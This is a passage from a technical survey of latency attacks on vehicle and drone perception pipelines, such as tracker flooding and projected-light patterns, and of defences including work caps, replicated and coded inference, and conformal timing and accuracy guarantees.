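Newer detectors skip box filtering and evaluate a fixed number of possible objects, so their running time hardly depends on the scene. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this protects the whole pipeline. Zonghua Gu leads both this work and the survey, so the survey's account of it is not independent confirmation.

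They tested three such detectors, YOLOv10-n, YOLO26-n and RT-DETR-l, on street scenes from the KITTI dataset. For each detector and perturbation budget, they computed one fixed pattern and added it to all 593 test frames. The detector ran on the GPU of a Jetson AGX Orin and the tracker on its CPU, with a combined deadline of 33 milliseconds.

The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal at every budget, but the false boxes slowed the trackers. With a budget of 8 steps out of 255 (8/255), pipelines with the tracker ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as usual and missed no deadlines. The table shows the results for YOLOv10-n with different trackers at four times that budget.

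| Tracker | Slowdown at 8/255 | Deadlines missed | Slowdown at 32/255 | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47 | 0% | 6.90 | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11 | 0% | 13.54 | 100% |
| DeepOCSORT | 2.12 | 0% | 13.15 | 100% |
| BoT-SORT with motion compensation | 1.14 | 12% | 3.30 | 100% |

BoT-SORT has the smallest slowdowns in the table, but it was the only tracker that missed deadlines at 8/255. It compares whole images to work out how the camera has moved, which takes 12 to 21 milliseconds however many boxes there are. This leaves so little spare time that it missed 7% of deadlines even at 4/255, where the attack slowed the pipeline by 1%.

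The other detectors also show that a slowdown factor alone is a poor guide to missed deadlines. At 32/255 with ByteTrack, the YOLO26-n pipeline became 3.1 times slower and missed no deadlines, while the RT-DETR-l pipeline became only 1.9 times slower but missed 26% of them, because it already used much more of the 33 milliseconds before the attack.

The timings exclude image preparation, so a complete system would have less time to spare. The 593 frames may include scenes from the same drives as the training frames, since Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues describe them as a fifth of a pool of frames. On four complete sequences they had kept separate, the average slowdowns with ByteTrack at 8/255 were similar, between 1.05 and 1.29.

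The attack is far from feasible on a street. The attacker has to know the detector's weights and change pixels all over the image after the camera has recorded it. An intruder with that access to the camera's software could simply withhold the frames. The detector also labelled many of the false boxes as objects such as chairs, umbrellas and a dining table, which a vehicle could discard before tracking.

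TrackFlood still shows that a pipeline's running time can vary even when its detector's running time is fixed. An attacker who adds false objects can make tracking take longer than the longest time measured in ordinary traffic, so a developer's timing argument cannot use that measurement as an upper bound.

### Attacks with projected light

In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector costing about $500 to throw patterns onto surfaces in a parking lot. They filmed the scene from the viewpoint of a passing vehicle and ran the videos through three trackers on desktop computers. Processing took 2.5 seconds on average, and between 0.8 and 5.7 seconds in individual settings. Tracking accounted for 99% of that time. The SlowTrack attack, adapted to the same projector, caused an average delay of 0.28 seconds.

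The street vehicle's camera delivers 24 frames in 0.8 seconds, more than the nine in which the vehicle has to detect a pedestrian. In 2.5 seconds the vehicle travels 25 metres, further than the 20 metres at which the pedestrian became visible.

These attacks have practical limits. They need a suitable surface and light that is not too bright, and Ma and colleagues did not try to hide the patterns. The attacker must also know which detector the vehicle uses, or at least have a short list of candidates. A pattern made for YOLOv5 hardly slowed YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but one made for all three delayed each of them by more than three seconds. Ma and colleagues did not attack a real self-driving vehicle, and the paper's often-cited 97% rate of collisions and ignored stop signs again comes from inserting delays into simulators.

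*Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* (Muller, Song and colleagues) presents a similar projector attack called DetStorm. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* reports delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Vehicles that share perception data by radio can also be slowed by messages from another vehicle. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack, which, according to the survey, pushed processing beyond three seconds per frame on a vehicle test bed.

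The physical studies make it plausible that someone without access to the vehicle's computers could delay the vehicle by seconds, but they do not give a success rate for an assurance case. None of the perception attacks compared in the survey took place on a fully deployed vehicle in traffic.

### When a slow stage makes the system fail

Gu, Gao and colleagues give a simple formula for how much of a slowdown the whole pipeline feels. Suppose the pipeline normally takes time T, one stage accounts for a share f of it, and an attack makes that stage A times slower. If the stages run one after another, the whole pipeline becomes

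1 + f × (A − 1)

times slower. It misses a deadline D if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

If the street vehicle's detector takes 30 milliseconds and its tracker takes 1, then T is 31 milliseconds and f is 1/31. The pipeline misses a 33.3-millisecond deadline once the tracker takes more than 3.3 times as long, at which point the whole pipeline has slowed by less than 8%. Reporting this as "an 8% slowdown" would make the attack sound harmless, even though it uses up all the vehicle's spare time.

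The formula no longer applies if the detector starts on the next frame while the tracker is still working on the last one. The tracker can then slow down a great deal without reducing the number of frames processed per second. Once it takes longer than the detector, it delays every frame.

The street vehicle can tolerate several late frames in an encounter, but not a long run of them. An attack on tracking is dangerous because the false tracks remain in the list and slow successive frames. In the TrackFlood tests, the tracker's time on one sequence rose from about 0.8 milliseconds to 2.5 to 3.0 milliseconds and stayed there. Developers should therefore report the longest run of missed deadlines and how long the system takes to recover after the attack ends.

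A moderate increase in work on a shared computer can cause long delays. In an attack called GateDrain, altered images made devices send nearly all their work to a shared server instead of about half. The server was already close to capacity, so when its load roughly doubled, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests increased tenfold.

The outcome of the attack also depends on how the vehicle responds when inference finishes late. The delay can cause a collision if the vehicle continues at the same speed. Stopping limits the effect to a blocked road, though the attacker may have intended that.

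### Capping the work

A *work budget* limits how many items a system admits to a computationally intensive stage. If at most 1,000 boxes enter the box filter, it makes at most 499,500 comparisons, whatever the attacker does. Limiting the number of boxes it outputs does not cap the comparisons, because the filter has usually made them all before the program shortens the list.

A limit on a model's output is easily confused with a limit on its computation. Monteuuis and colleagues lowered a common limit on the detector's final output from 300 boxes to 10, and the number of boxes under four attacks fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. Gu, Gao and colleagues point out that this does not show that the filter ran any faster. The lower limit does help the tracker by sending it fewer boxes per frame, but 10 boxes per frame and a memory of 30 frames can still add up to 300 tracks. When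 a language model writes its answer, limiting the output also limits the computation, because each token takes one more step.

A work budget limits computation whether or not an attack is detected, so an attacker cannot evade it by making the input look normal. Methods that try to clean the image first are easier to defeat. When Ma and colleagues optimised SlowPerception's patterns to account for the cleaning step, the patterns regained most of their effect, unless the cleaning was strong enough to ruin detection in ordinary scenes as well.

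But a budget also discards genuine detections whenever a scene contains more objects than the budget allows. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues measured this by placing a cap between the detector and ByteTrack. The table shows how many detections on unattacked images passed the cap, and how much slower the pipeline was under the 8/255 attack.

| Detector | Boxes admitted per frame | Normal detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
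|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | no cap | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR-l | 40 | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR-l | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
| YOLO26-n | no cap | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26-n | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26-n | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

With RT-DETR-l, the tightest cap discarded 58% of normal detections to remove an 8% slowdown that had caused no missed deadlines, so it did more harm than good. A cap might be justified at 32/255, where deadlines were missed, but the published results for the cap cover only the weaker attack.

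The percentages also count all detections equally, so they do not show whether the discarded boxes were pedestrians, parked cars or mistakes. The cap keeps the boxes with the highest confidence, so an attacker who knows about it could try to give false boxes higher confidence than real ones. If this worked, detection would finish on time, but the vehicle could miss a pedestrian whose box had been discarded.

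Caps inside the tracker have done better against a stronger attack. TrackShield, another system from Gu's group, limits how many tracks and boxes enter each round of matching, based on the numbers seen in normal scenes. According to the survey, these caps alone reduced the tracking time under SlowTrack from 140 to 12.6 milliseconds. Deleting suspicious tracks as well cut it to 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. At a cautious setting, tracking accuracy in normal scenes fell by about one point. At the most aggressive setting, it fell from 57 to 15. The defence did not restore accuracy during an attack, and its developers did not test it against an attacker who had adapted to it.

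A cap also protects only the processing that comes after it. With a different tracker, which first computes a description of each object's appearance, the attacked tracking stage took 10.94 seconds despite TrackShield. The program spent 10.85 of those seconds computing the descriptions, before the boxes reached the cap.

For the street vehicle, the developer could set each cap high enough to admit everyone at the most crowded crossing in the operating domain. The timing test then has to run with every stage at its cap simultaneously, because an attacker can fill them all. If the pipeline misses its deadline in that test, the developer needs a faster tracker or a less crowded operating domain, because lowering the caps to meet the deadline would make the vehicle ignore people.

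## Inference spread over unreliable or compromised machines

A small drone may not be able to carry a computer fast enough for its detector. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (Nan, Han et al., 2025) cites a time of 1.8 seconds per image for a small object detector on a Raspberry Pi. The street vehicle would travel 18 metres in that time. A drone or vehicle can instead send images to a nearby server or to teammates with spare capacity. The results then depend on a radio link that may be slow, jammed or absent, and on machines that an opponent may control.

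A compromised machine can return any answer, so the usual bound is on the number of unreliable machines rather than a perturbation budget. Of the N machines that do the work, called *workers*, at most E return false answers and at most S are late. SCRAMBLE's proposal calls this kind of setting an adversarial control plane.

### Voting among copies

The simplest defence is to send the same image to several workers and accept an answer once E + 1 of them agree on it. The E liars cannot reach that number alone, so at least one honest worker must have given the accepted answer. In the worst case, S honest workers are late and E others lie, which leaves N − S − E honest answers on time. The vehicle therefore needs N − S − E ≥ E + 1, or

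N ≥ 2E + S + 1.

To tolerate E machines that return wrong answers and S that respond late, the vehicle needs 2E + S + 1 copies of each inference, each run on a different machine. With one copy fewer, it could receive E correct answers and E identical wrong ones, and could not tell which were correct. Tolerating one wrong answer and one late machine therefore requires four copies.

Suppose one of the four workers returns false answers and each of the other three is late for 10% of frames. If the delays are independent, at least two correct answers arrive on time for 97% of frames. If all three workers are late together because they share a jammed radio channel, the figure is only 90%. A single jammer can easily make more than S workers late.

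The limit on how many workers can return false results also needs a justification. If all workers run the same software, one vulnerability could give an opponent control of all of them. An opponent who can impersonate workers over the radio could also cast several votes, so each worker has to prove its identity.

Even a justified vote protects only against unreliable or compromised machines. All the machines run the same detector on the same image, so a printed patch that makes the detector miss a pedestrian on one honest machine makes it miss the pedestrian on every honest machine.

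### A linear example

Replication takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because each one needs its own set of copies. *Coded inference* reduces the number of runs by sending the workers mixtures of the inputs. Dinh and Lee (2021) explain the idea with two inputs and three workers in *Coded-InvNet for Resilient Prediction Serving Systems*.

Suppose a vehicle needs to compute f(x) = 3x for the inputs 2 and 4. One worker computes f(2) = 6, another computes f(4) = 12, and a third computes f(3) = 9, using the average of the inputs. If the answer for 4 is late, the vehicle can recover it as 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. Any two of the three answers are enough to recover both results. Replication would need four runs instead of three to tolerate one late worker.

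With a fourth worker, the vehicle can correct one false answer. The inputs are placed on a straight line, with 2 at position 0 and 4 at position 1, so the line has 6 at position 2 and 8 at position 3. The four workers should return 6, 12, 18 and 24, which also lie on a straight line because f is linear. If the worker at position 1 returns 15 instead, the other three answers still lie on one line. No other line can pass through three of the four points, because it would share at least two points with the first line and so be the same line. The vehicle can therefore reject the 15 and read the correct value, 12, off the line. Replication would need six runs to correct the same error.

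Suppose a computation is coded across N workers so that r correct results are enough to work out all the others. According to *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (2026), the code can correct false results from at most (N − S − r)/2 workers when S workers are late and the arithmetic has no rounding errors. A worker that returns a false result therefore uses up two spare results, compared with one for a late worker.

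### Why neural networks allow only approximate recovery

The example works because the output for an average of inputs is the average of their outputs. Even a single ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, lacks this property. For inputs of −2 and 4, the outputs are 0 and 4. Their average input is 1, for which the ReLU outputs 1. If the second output is missing, the recovery formula gives 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 instead of 4.

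Exact codes exist for polynomials, but *NeRCC* (Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2024) points out that the number of workers they need grows with the polynomial's degree multiplied by the number of inputs. A polynomial that closely approximated a deep network would need a very high degree, and therefore many workers. Mixed images are also unlike anything in the training data. For example, the average of an empty street and a street with a pedestrian shows a half-transparent person.

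Recovery can magnify the resulting errors. If one extra worker processes the average of k inputs, the vehicle recovers a missing answer by multiplying that worker's result by k and subtracting the other answers, which also multiplies any error in the result by k. Dinh and Lee reduce the error by designing most of the network to be invertible and training a small program to mix the inputs. With ten workers, their method recovered a missing prediction correctly 85.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% for an earlier method. However, a developer would have to replace the existing network to use it.

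### ApproxIFER and NeRCC

*ApproxIFER* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2021) leaves the network unchanged. It fits a smooth curve through the K inputs and sends each worker a different point on it. The correct outputs then lie approximately on another curve. The vehicle reconstructs that curve from the replies and evaluates it at the positions of the original inputs to estimate their outputs.

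To find the machines that return false answers, ApproxIFER treats the output curve as a ratio of two polynomials and multiplies both by a third polynomial that is zero at those machines' positions. This removes the false answers from the equations. The vehicle does not know the positions in advance, but it can solve for the 2(K + E) coefficients of the two products. It therefore has to wait for that many replies.

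| Inputs | Liars | Late workers | Runs with replication | Runs with ApproxIFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 24 | 13 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 27 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 84 | 30 |

The savings come from processing many inputs together, but collecting them can take too long on a vehicle with one camera. Collecting 12 frames at 30 frames a second would make the first frame wait 0.37 seconds, longer than the 0.3 seconds the street vehicle has to detect a pedestrian. Coding suits a vehicle with many cameras, or a server that handles many vehicles at once.

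The method also reduces accuracy, whereas replication does not. With eight inputs and one late worker, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by between 12% and 16% across five networks. With 12 inputs and two workers returning false answers, the loss was at most 5%, probably because the method then uses 28 workers and has many more points from which to reconstruct the curve. These tests did not simulate a realistic attack, because Soleymani and colleagues picked the faulty workers at random and had them add random noise to their answers. An attacker who wanted to hide a pedestrian would coordinate the compromised workers and have them return plausible false answers.

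NeRCC deals only with late workers. Moradi and Maddah-Ali let the curves pass near the points rather than exactly through them, which makes the curves smoother. They used 200 workers for 50 inputs, and dozens of the workers were late. The recovered answers kept 99.8% of the original accuracy for a small digit classifier, 90% for a larger network on CIFAR-10 and 82% for a vision transformer with 1,000 classes. An earlier coding method kept 99%, 87% and 80%.

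The NeRCC paper does not compare the method with replication, which would be a strong competitor. With 200 workers, replication could send each of the 50 inputs to four workers. If 60 workers were late at random, all four would be late for only 0.8% of inputs. If 140 were late, this would rise to 24%. Coding is therefore most attractive when most workers are late or when an opponent can choose which ones to delay.

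Neither paper measured how much latency coding saves. Soleymani and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. Dinh and Lee timed their system on a cloud cluster and found the extra computation negligible, but a cloud network is much more dependable than a radio link to a moving vehicle. All these tests used classifiers, which output a fixed number of scores. A detector returns boxes that vary in number and order, so it is not obvious how to fit a curve through them.

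### Newer work on lying workers

Work in 2025 and 2026 concentrated on adversaries who carefully choose the false results that compromised machines return. *General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) assumes an adversary who knows the inputs, the network and the code, and controls all the compromised machines. Its method fits a smooth curve to all the returned results without trying to identify the compromised machines. The smoothness limits how far a few false results can bend the curve.

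Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, extend the analysis to functions with many inputs and outputs, such as neural networks. The developer sets a smoothing parameter λ. More smoothing weakens the lies but also flattens real features of the curve. For large N, the bound on the mean squared error has two main parts:

- an error from smoothing, proportional to λ^(3/4);
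- an error from lies, proportional to (E/N)² × λ^(−1/2).

Setting λ in proportion to (E/N)^(8/5) best balances the two parts of the bound, which then both shrink in proportion to (E/N)^(6/5). Reducing the share of workers returning false results from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would lower the bound by a factor of about 16.

If a fixed share of the workers returns false answers, adding more workers cannot remove the error completely. The 2025 paper proves that for some functions no smooth code of this type can remove it. The 2026 paper proves a minimum error for its own method that holds for any function. If there are K inputs and E of the N workers can return any value between −T and T, the worst-case mean squared error is at least (T²/K) × (E/N)². For ten inputs, scores between −1 and 1, and a tenth of the workers returning false answers, that is 0.001. Although this average is small, the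 proof constructs an attack that concentrates the whole error on one score of one input, shifting it by at least 0.1, which could change a close decision about a pedestrian.

The upper bound is less useful for a team of five drones because it contains unknown constants and holds only for a sufficiently large number of workers. In tests with a small digit classifier, the error fell at least as fast as predicted, but the tests used only one attack and measured squared error, not how many labels were wrong. Moradi and colleagues also leave open how to handle a group that includes both late workers and workers that return false results.

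Borah and Harshan (2026), in *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms*, handle both. They choose the workers' positions on the curve so that the correct answers approximately follow a known error-correcting code. ApproxIFER must be given the number of workers that return false answers in advance, and it discards those answers. Borah and Harshan's method can estimate this number, at least when rounding errors are negligible, and corrects the false answers so that they still help to reconstruct the curve.

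The code is only approximate, so the developer has to choose how much detail it should represent. More detail fits the curve better but leaves fewer spare equations for identifying workers that return false results. The best choice also depends on rounding errors. If the vehicle already classes certain workers as untrustworthy, Borah and Harshan recommend giving them positions where false results are easiest to locate rather than excluding them, because fewer results would make the reconstruction less accurate.

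The vehicle also has to do the decoding, which must take less time than running the network. Moradi and colleagues estimate that the computation ApproxIFER needs to identify workers that return false results grows with the cube of the number of workers, while decoding in their own method grows linearly.

### Splitting one network between device and server

A vehicle with one trusted server can run the first layers of a network itself and send the intermediate result to the server, which runs the rest. The amount of data sent depends heavily on where the network is split. In Nan and colleagues' measurements, the input to AlexNet, an older image classifier, was 0.574 MB. After the second of eight blocks, the data was only 0.18 MB, and 90% of the computation remained for the server. At 100 megabits a second, splitting there cuts the transmission time from 46 to 14 milliseconds. The first block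 of another network, ResNet152, produced 3.06 MB of output, so splitting after it would be much worse than sending the image.

Nan and colleagues choose the split, the device's clock rate and its share of the radio bandwidth to save energy, while keeping the probability of a missed deadline at or below a chosen risk ε. They do not assume any particular distribution of running times. If the total time has mean μ and standard deviation s, the deadline D is safe for every possible distribution when

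μ + s × √((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ D.

The next table applies this to the street vehicle, assuming a mean of 25 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 1 millisecond.

| Chosen risk ε | Standard deviations to add | Shortest safe deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3.96 | 29 ms |
| 2% | 7 | 32 ms |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 57 ms |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 1,025 ms |

The vehicle's 33-millisecond deadline is compatible with a risk of 2% but not 0.1%. If the times followed a bell curve, 30 milliseconds would be enough even for a risk of one in a million. A bound that holds for any distribution therefore adds little time for moderate risks but a great deal for the small risks that safety cases require.

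Nan and colleagues found that tasks missed their deadlines much less often than the chosen risk level allowed. At a level of 6%, fewer than 1% did. One reason is that the method plans for the worst possible distribution of running times, and real running times are less extreme. Another is that it uses the largest variance measured at any clock rate. The extra margin is safe but can waste energy. At the 6% level, the method used nearly 40% less energy with AlexNet and 8% less with ResNet152 than planning for the longest measured times. At 2%, it used more energy with ResNet152 than planning for the longest times did.

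These results come from simulations based on 500 timed runs per block, too few to reveal a stall that happens once in 50,000 runs. The method also assumes that each device has its own share of the server and that the state of the radio channel is known exactly, so the formula includes no variation in transmission time. If a jammer reduced the link from 100 to 20 megabits a second, sending AlexNet's 0.18 MB would take 72 milliseconds instead of 14, a delay that the chosen 6% does not cover.

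### When the link is cut

If the link fails completely, all N workers are late and neither voting nor coding can recover an answer. If the neural network is split, the vehicle is left with an intermediate result, not a detection. A vehicle that stored only the first layers could not finish the computation. In Nan and colleagues' setup, each device stores the whole network and could finish the computation itself, but probably not by the deadline.

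Extra workers help only if they fail independently. If four servers share one radio mast, jamming the mast cuts off all four. The developer should count independent links as well as workers, and test the vehicle with all links down at once. To meet the pedestrian requirement, the vehicle must either be able to produce three timely correct outputs in nine frames on its own or drive slowly enough not to need them.

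### Teammates who share what they see

Vehicles can also share observations, for example to warn each other of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. Voting is much weaker here because the vehicles do not all see the same scene. If only two of five drones can see a crossing and they disagree about whether a person is there, the other three cannot settle the question. The requirement of 2E + S + 1 applies to the number of vehicles that can see a particular place, not to the size of the team.

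Requiring E + 1 matching reports would also discard the observations that make sharing worthwhile, such as those from the only drone that can see behind the van. Accepting every report would let one compromised machine stop traffic by reporting pedestrians who do not exist. The two errors have unequal consequences, so a vehicle could brake for an unconfirmed pedestrian but never ignore its own sensors because another machine reports an empty road. A compromised machine could then cause unnecessary stops, but could not make the vehicle overlook a pedestrian its own sensors had detected.

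Reports from uncompromised vehicles can also conflict. If a vehicle is moving at 10 metres a second, a position report that is 0.3 seconds old places it 3 metres from its true position. Reports need reliable timestamps, or the receiver may mistake a delayed report for a false one.

A compromised teammate can also delay the others, as in the CP-FREEZER attack. Limiting how much work each sender can impose reduces the damage. For example, a vehicle that has time to process 100 shared objects from five teammates could accept at most 20 from each. A compromised teammate could then waste only its own 20 places, whereas with a single shared limit of 100, it could fill the whole list with false objects and crowd out a genuine warning.

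## Combining accuracy and latency in one guarantee

The street vehicle needs at least three timely correct outputs from its detector in the first nine frames that show a pedestrian. A wrong output is as useless to it as a late one, so it makes sense to limit the two together:

> For every adversary A in a stated set 𝒜, the probability that an output is wrong or late while A attacks is at most δ.

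An output is *late* if it misses its deadline and *wrong* if it is incorrect regardless of when it arrives. An output that is both late and wrong counts as one failure. A refusal to answer also has to count as a failure. Some systems abstain when they cannot certify an answer, and Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can trigger these refusals.

An adversary here is a strategy that specifies how the attacker responds to anything they might observe. The set 𝒜 should include strategies that alter images, slow the computer down, do both, or do nothing. The probability is taken over what the attacker does not control, usually the choice of encounter, ordinary variation in running time, and any random numbers the vehicle draws.

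### Why the order of the words matters

Suppose 100 street scenes are equally common and an attacker can print any one of 100 patches. Each patch hides the pedestrian in exactly one scene, and no two patches work in the same scene. Whichever patch the attacker prints, the detector fails in 1% of encounters. But some patch works in every scene, so if the attacker can see the scene first and then show the matching patch on a screen, the detector fails in 100% of encounters. The guarantee covers both cases, provided that 𝒜 specifies what the attacker can observe before acting.

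The guarantee also does not average over adversaries. As with tests on random patches, a low average could hide one attack that always works.

### Adding the two error rates

Suppose the developer has shown that, for every adversary in 𝒜, an output is wrong with probability at most α and late with probability at most β. Then

P(wrong or late) = P(wrong) + P(late) − P(both) ≤ α + β.

With α = 0.07 and β = 0.03, at most 10% of outputs are wrong or late. This bound does not assume that errors and delays are independent. Assuming independence would lower it only to 9.79%, and an attacker could easily violate that assumption by delaying the frames that the detector gets right.

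The sum α + β holds only for adversaries that both bounds cover. If α comes from proofs about adversarial patches and β from timing tests on ordinary images, that may leave only the case of no attack. The error probabilities of the two bounds also add, so if each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95%.

A developer may prefer to state accuracy only for outputs that arrive on time, because the planner uses only those. If at most a fraction α of all outputs are wrong and at most a fraction β are late, the error rate among timely outputs can be as high as α/(1 − β), since all the errors may fall among them. *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees* (Kalør and Ohtsuki, 2025) compensates by calibrating its models to the stricter rate α(1 − β). The error rate among timely outputs is then at most α, and the total failure rate is at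 most (1 − β)α + β.

### When a slowdown changes the model

The sum is wrong if the developer measured α on one model and an attack makes the vehicle switch to another. Suppose the vehicle switches to a smaller detector whenever the computer is busy. The large detector is wrong on 7% of frames and the small one on 20%. An attacker who keeps the computer busy causes no late outputs, but 20% of outputs are now wrong, twice the supposed limit of 10%.

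*Denial of Deadline* (Tavori, Sela and colleagues, 2026) simulates such an attack on a driving system. A small model in the vehicle processes every frame, and a larger model in the cloud processes one frame in every five to ten. The vehicle uses the cloud's result only if it arrives within 250 milliseconds. The attacker is an ordinary customer of the same cloud service who sends valid requests in short bursts, waiting between bursts until the service has shut down the extra servers it started. About 4,000 requests raised the 99th-percentile response time for other users from 92 milliseconds to 2 seconds.

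The vehicle still had an output for every frame, so a monitor that counted missed deadlines would not have detected a problem. But tracking quality, measured by the standard HOTA score, fell by 7.0 points on average, almost to the level of the small model alone. The same delays lowered the score by only 2.0 points in some stretches of video and by 18.7 in others. Accuracy for some rare objects, such as stop signs, fell by nearly half.

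The bound α therefore has to hold for every branch the attacker can force. Even that is not enough if the choice of branch depends on the image. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) gives a counterexample for networks with early exits. Suppose each of three exits produces a prediction set that contains a single wrong label for 7% of images and two labels, one of them correct, for the rest. The system stops at the first exit that gives a single label. If no two exits are wrong on the same image, the system stops early on exactly the images where an exit is wrong, and its error rate is 21%.

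Similarly, an attacker who can see the scene could choose to overload the street vehicle's computer only when the small detector is about to fail. The large detector would still make its own errors, so up to 27% of outputs could be wrong. A developer can add up the error rates of all the branches, or design the system so that the choice between them cannot matter.

Habib and Shihab do the latter. At each exit, they give every label its worst score so far, and they calibrate a single threshold on the worst score over all exits. A label that has dropped out can never return, so every earlier set contains the final one. The final set is an ordinary conformal set with coverage of at least 1 − α. If a slowdown forces the network to stop early, the set may be larger, but its coverage is still at least 1 − α.

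Habib and Shihab tested eight combinations of language task and model with a coverage target of 90%. They measured 81.4% coverage when the system chose among separately calibrated exits and 90.1% with their method, which took 71% of the full network's running time. Dividing α by the number of exits is also valid but needs far more calibration data. With 24 exits, 100 possible labels and 100 calibration images, that approach returned all 100 labels every time, while the single threshold returned about three. The guarantee still requires exchangeable images, so it protects against an attacker who controls the load but not against one who also alters the images.

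### Conformal bounds on running time

The conformal argument works for running times as well as for scores. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the general form, in which earlier values of any quantity give an upper bound on the next one. Suppose the developer times 999 runs of the street vehicle's pipeline and wants β = 0.03. The bound is the 970th shortest time, because 1,000 × 0.97 = 970. If that time is below 33 milliseconds, the probability that the next run is late is at most 3%.

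A conformal bound does not require the developer to assume a particular distribution for the slowest running times, which is an advantage when there are few measurements. *Statistical Analysis for Energy-Efficient Satellite Edge Computing with Latency Guarantees* (2026) fits a gamma distribution to running times on small GPUs. With few samples, the fit underestimated the slowest times, and the share of missed deadlines was well above the 5% target, settling near it only after about 1,000 runs. A conformal bound accounts for the number of runs, but a very small β still requires many of them, at least 999,999 for a β of one in a million.

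A single bound on running time is wasteful if the computer is sometimes busy and sometimes idle. In *Interference-Aware Edge Runtime Prediction with Conformal Matrix Completion*, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) predict running time from the program, the device and the other programs running at the same time. Their data include about 411,000 measurements on 24 devices, with up to three competing programs, which sometimes slowed the measured program by a factor of 20. They calibrate the predictions separately for each number of competing programs, so the bounds remain valid if the computer becomes busier more often, as long as conditions at each level of competition stay as they were during calibration.

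The bound no longer holds when new runs are not exchangeable with the timed ones. This happens if the vehicle switches to a lower power mode or an update adds a program that was not running during calibration. Consecutive frames are not exchangeable with independent runs either, because delays come in bursts.

An attacker can also break exchangeability by choosing an input that is slow to process. Huang and colleagues assume that a program keeps receiving the same kind of data, and they treat a program with different data as a different program. Under that rule, a pipeline given an image designed to flood the tracker with false objects counts as a different program, one with no timing measurements.

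The bound holds again if the pipeline is timed with every work budget full and all competing programs at full load. It also covers attacks that cause less work, as long as less work never takes more time.

### From frames to encounters

With α = 0.07 and β = 0.03, each of the nine outputs in an encounter fails with a probability of at most 10%. The vehicle misses the pedestrian if at least seven fail, leaving fewer than three timely correct outputs. If failures are independent, the probability of this is

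36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ ≈ 0.000003.

| How the failures occur | Encounters with fewer than three timely correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Independently | 3 in a million |
| All nine together | 10% |
| Exactly seven at a time | 12.9% |

All three cases have the same failure rate per frame. The last row shows the worst case that the per-frame guarantee permits. An encounter has 0.9 failed outputs on average, and the attacker needs seven to hide the pedestrian, so the attack can succeed in at most 0.9 ÷ 7, or about 13%, of encounters.

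An attacker aims for the second or third row, and many attacks produce such patterns without special effort because a patch stays in view throughout the encounter and false tracks slow consecutive frames. Even without an attacker, Kang measured a probability of up to 0.74 that one missed deadline would follow another. If the vehicle's late frames followed that pattern and made up 3% of all frames, the first seven frames would all be late in about one in 200 encounters (0.03 × 0.74⁶). If late frames were independent, this would happen in about one in 46 billion encounters.

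If the developer cannot show how failures depend on one another, the per-frame guarantee has to be strict enough for the worst case. To miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, the vehicle could then tolerate only about one failed output in 13,000.

A guarantee for whole encounters avoids the problem, but the developer then has to divide the tolerable failures between wrong outputs and late ones. Four wrong and three late outputs cause the vehicle to miss the pedestrian just as seven wrong or seven late ones do, so showing that the last two cases are rare is not enough. The developer could allow up to four wrong outputs and two late ones per encounter. If more than four are wrong in at most 7% of encounters, and more than two are late in at most 3%, the vehicle has at least three timely correct outputs in at least 90% of encounters, whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent.

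### Weakly hard deadlines

Real-time engineers call a deadline *weakly hard* if it allows at most m misses in any k consecutive runs. *REPOSE* (2026), which applies the idea to control systems, notes that an ordinary hard deadline is the special case m = 0. Since a pedestrian can step out at any frame, the street vehicle's requirement must hold over any nine consecutive frames. It is therefore weakly hard with m = 6 and k = 9, except that wrong outputs also count as misses.

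The definition accounts for how failures are spread over time, which a failure rate does not. A detector that fails on every tenth frame meets the requirement, but one that fails on 10 frames in a row and then works for 90 violates it, even though both have a failure rate of 10%.

*REPOSE* uses the tolerated misses to make time for security work, such as checks that would not otherwise fit into the schedule. This is reasonable when misses are otherwise rare, but each miss used this way is one fewer that an attacker has to cause. If security checks made two of every nine outputs late, an attacker would have to cause only five failures, instead of seven, to hide the pedestrian.

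### Certification in 33 milliseconds

Measures that lower α often raise β. Randomized smoothing is an extreme case because it runs the network many times per image. Lin and colleagues timed it on a Jetson Orin Nano with a 110-layer network and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 91.8 seconds. At that speed, the network can process 36 copies in one 33-millisecond frame. Even their approximate method took 2.8 seconds, or 84 frames.

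Protecting latency can also reduce accuracy. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe a training method that makes networks with early exits resist slowdown attacks. The method brought the average exit under attack from layer 11.5 back to about layer 6, which is normal for unattacked images, but accuracy fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

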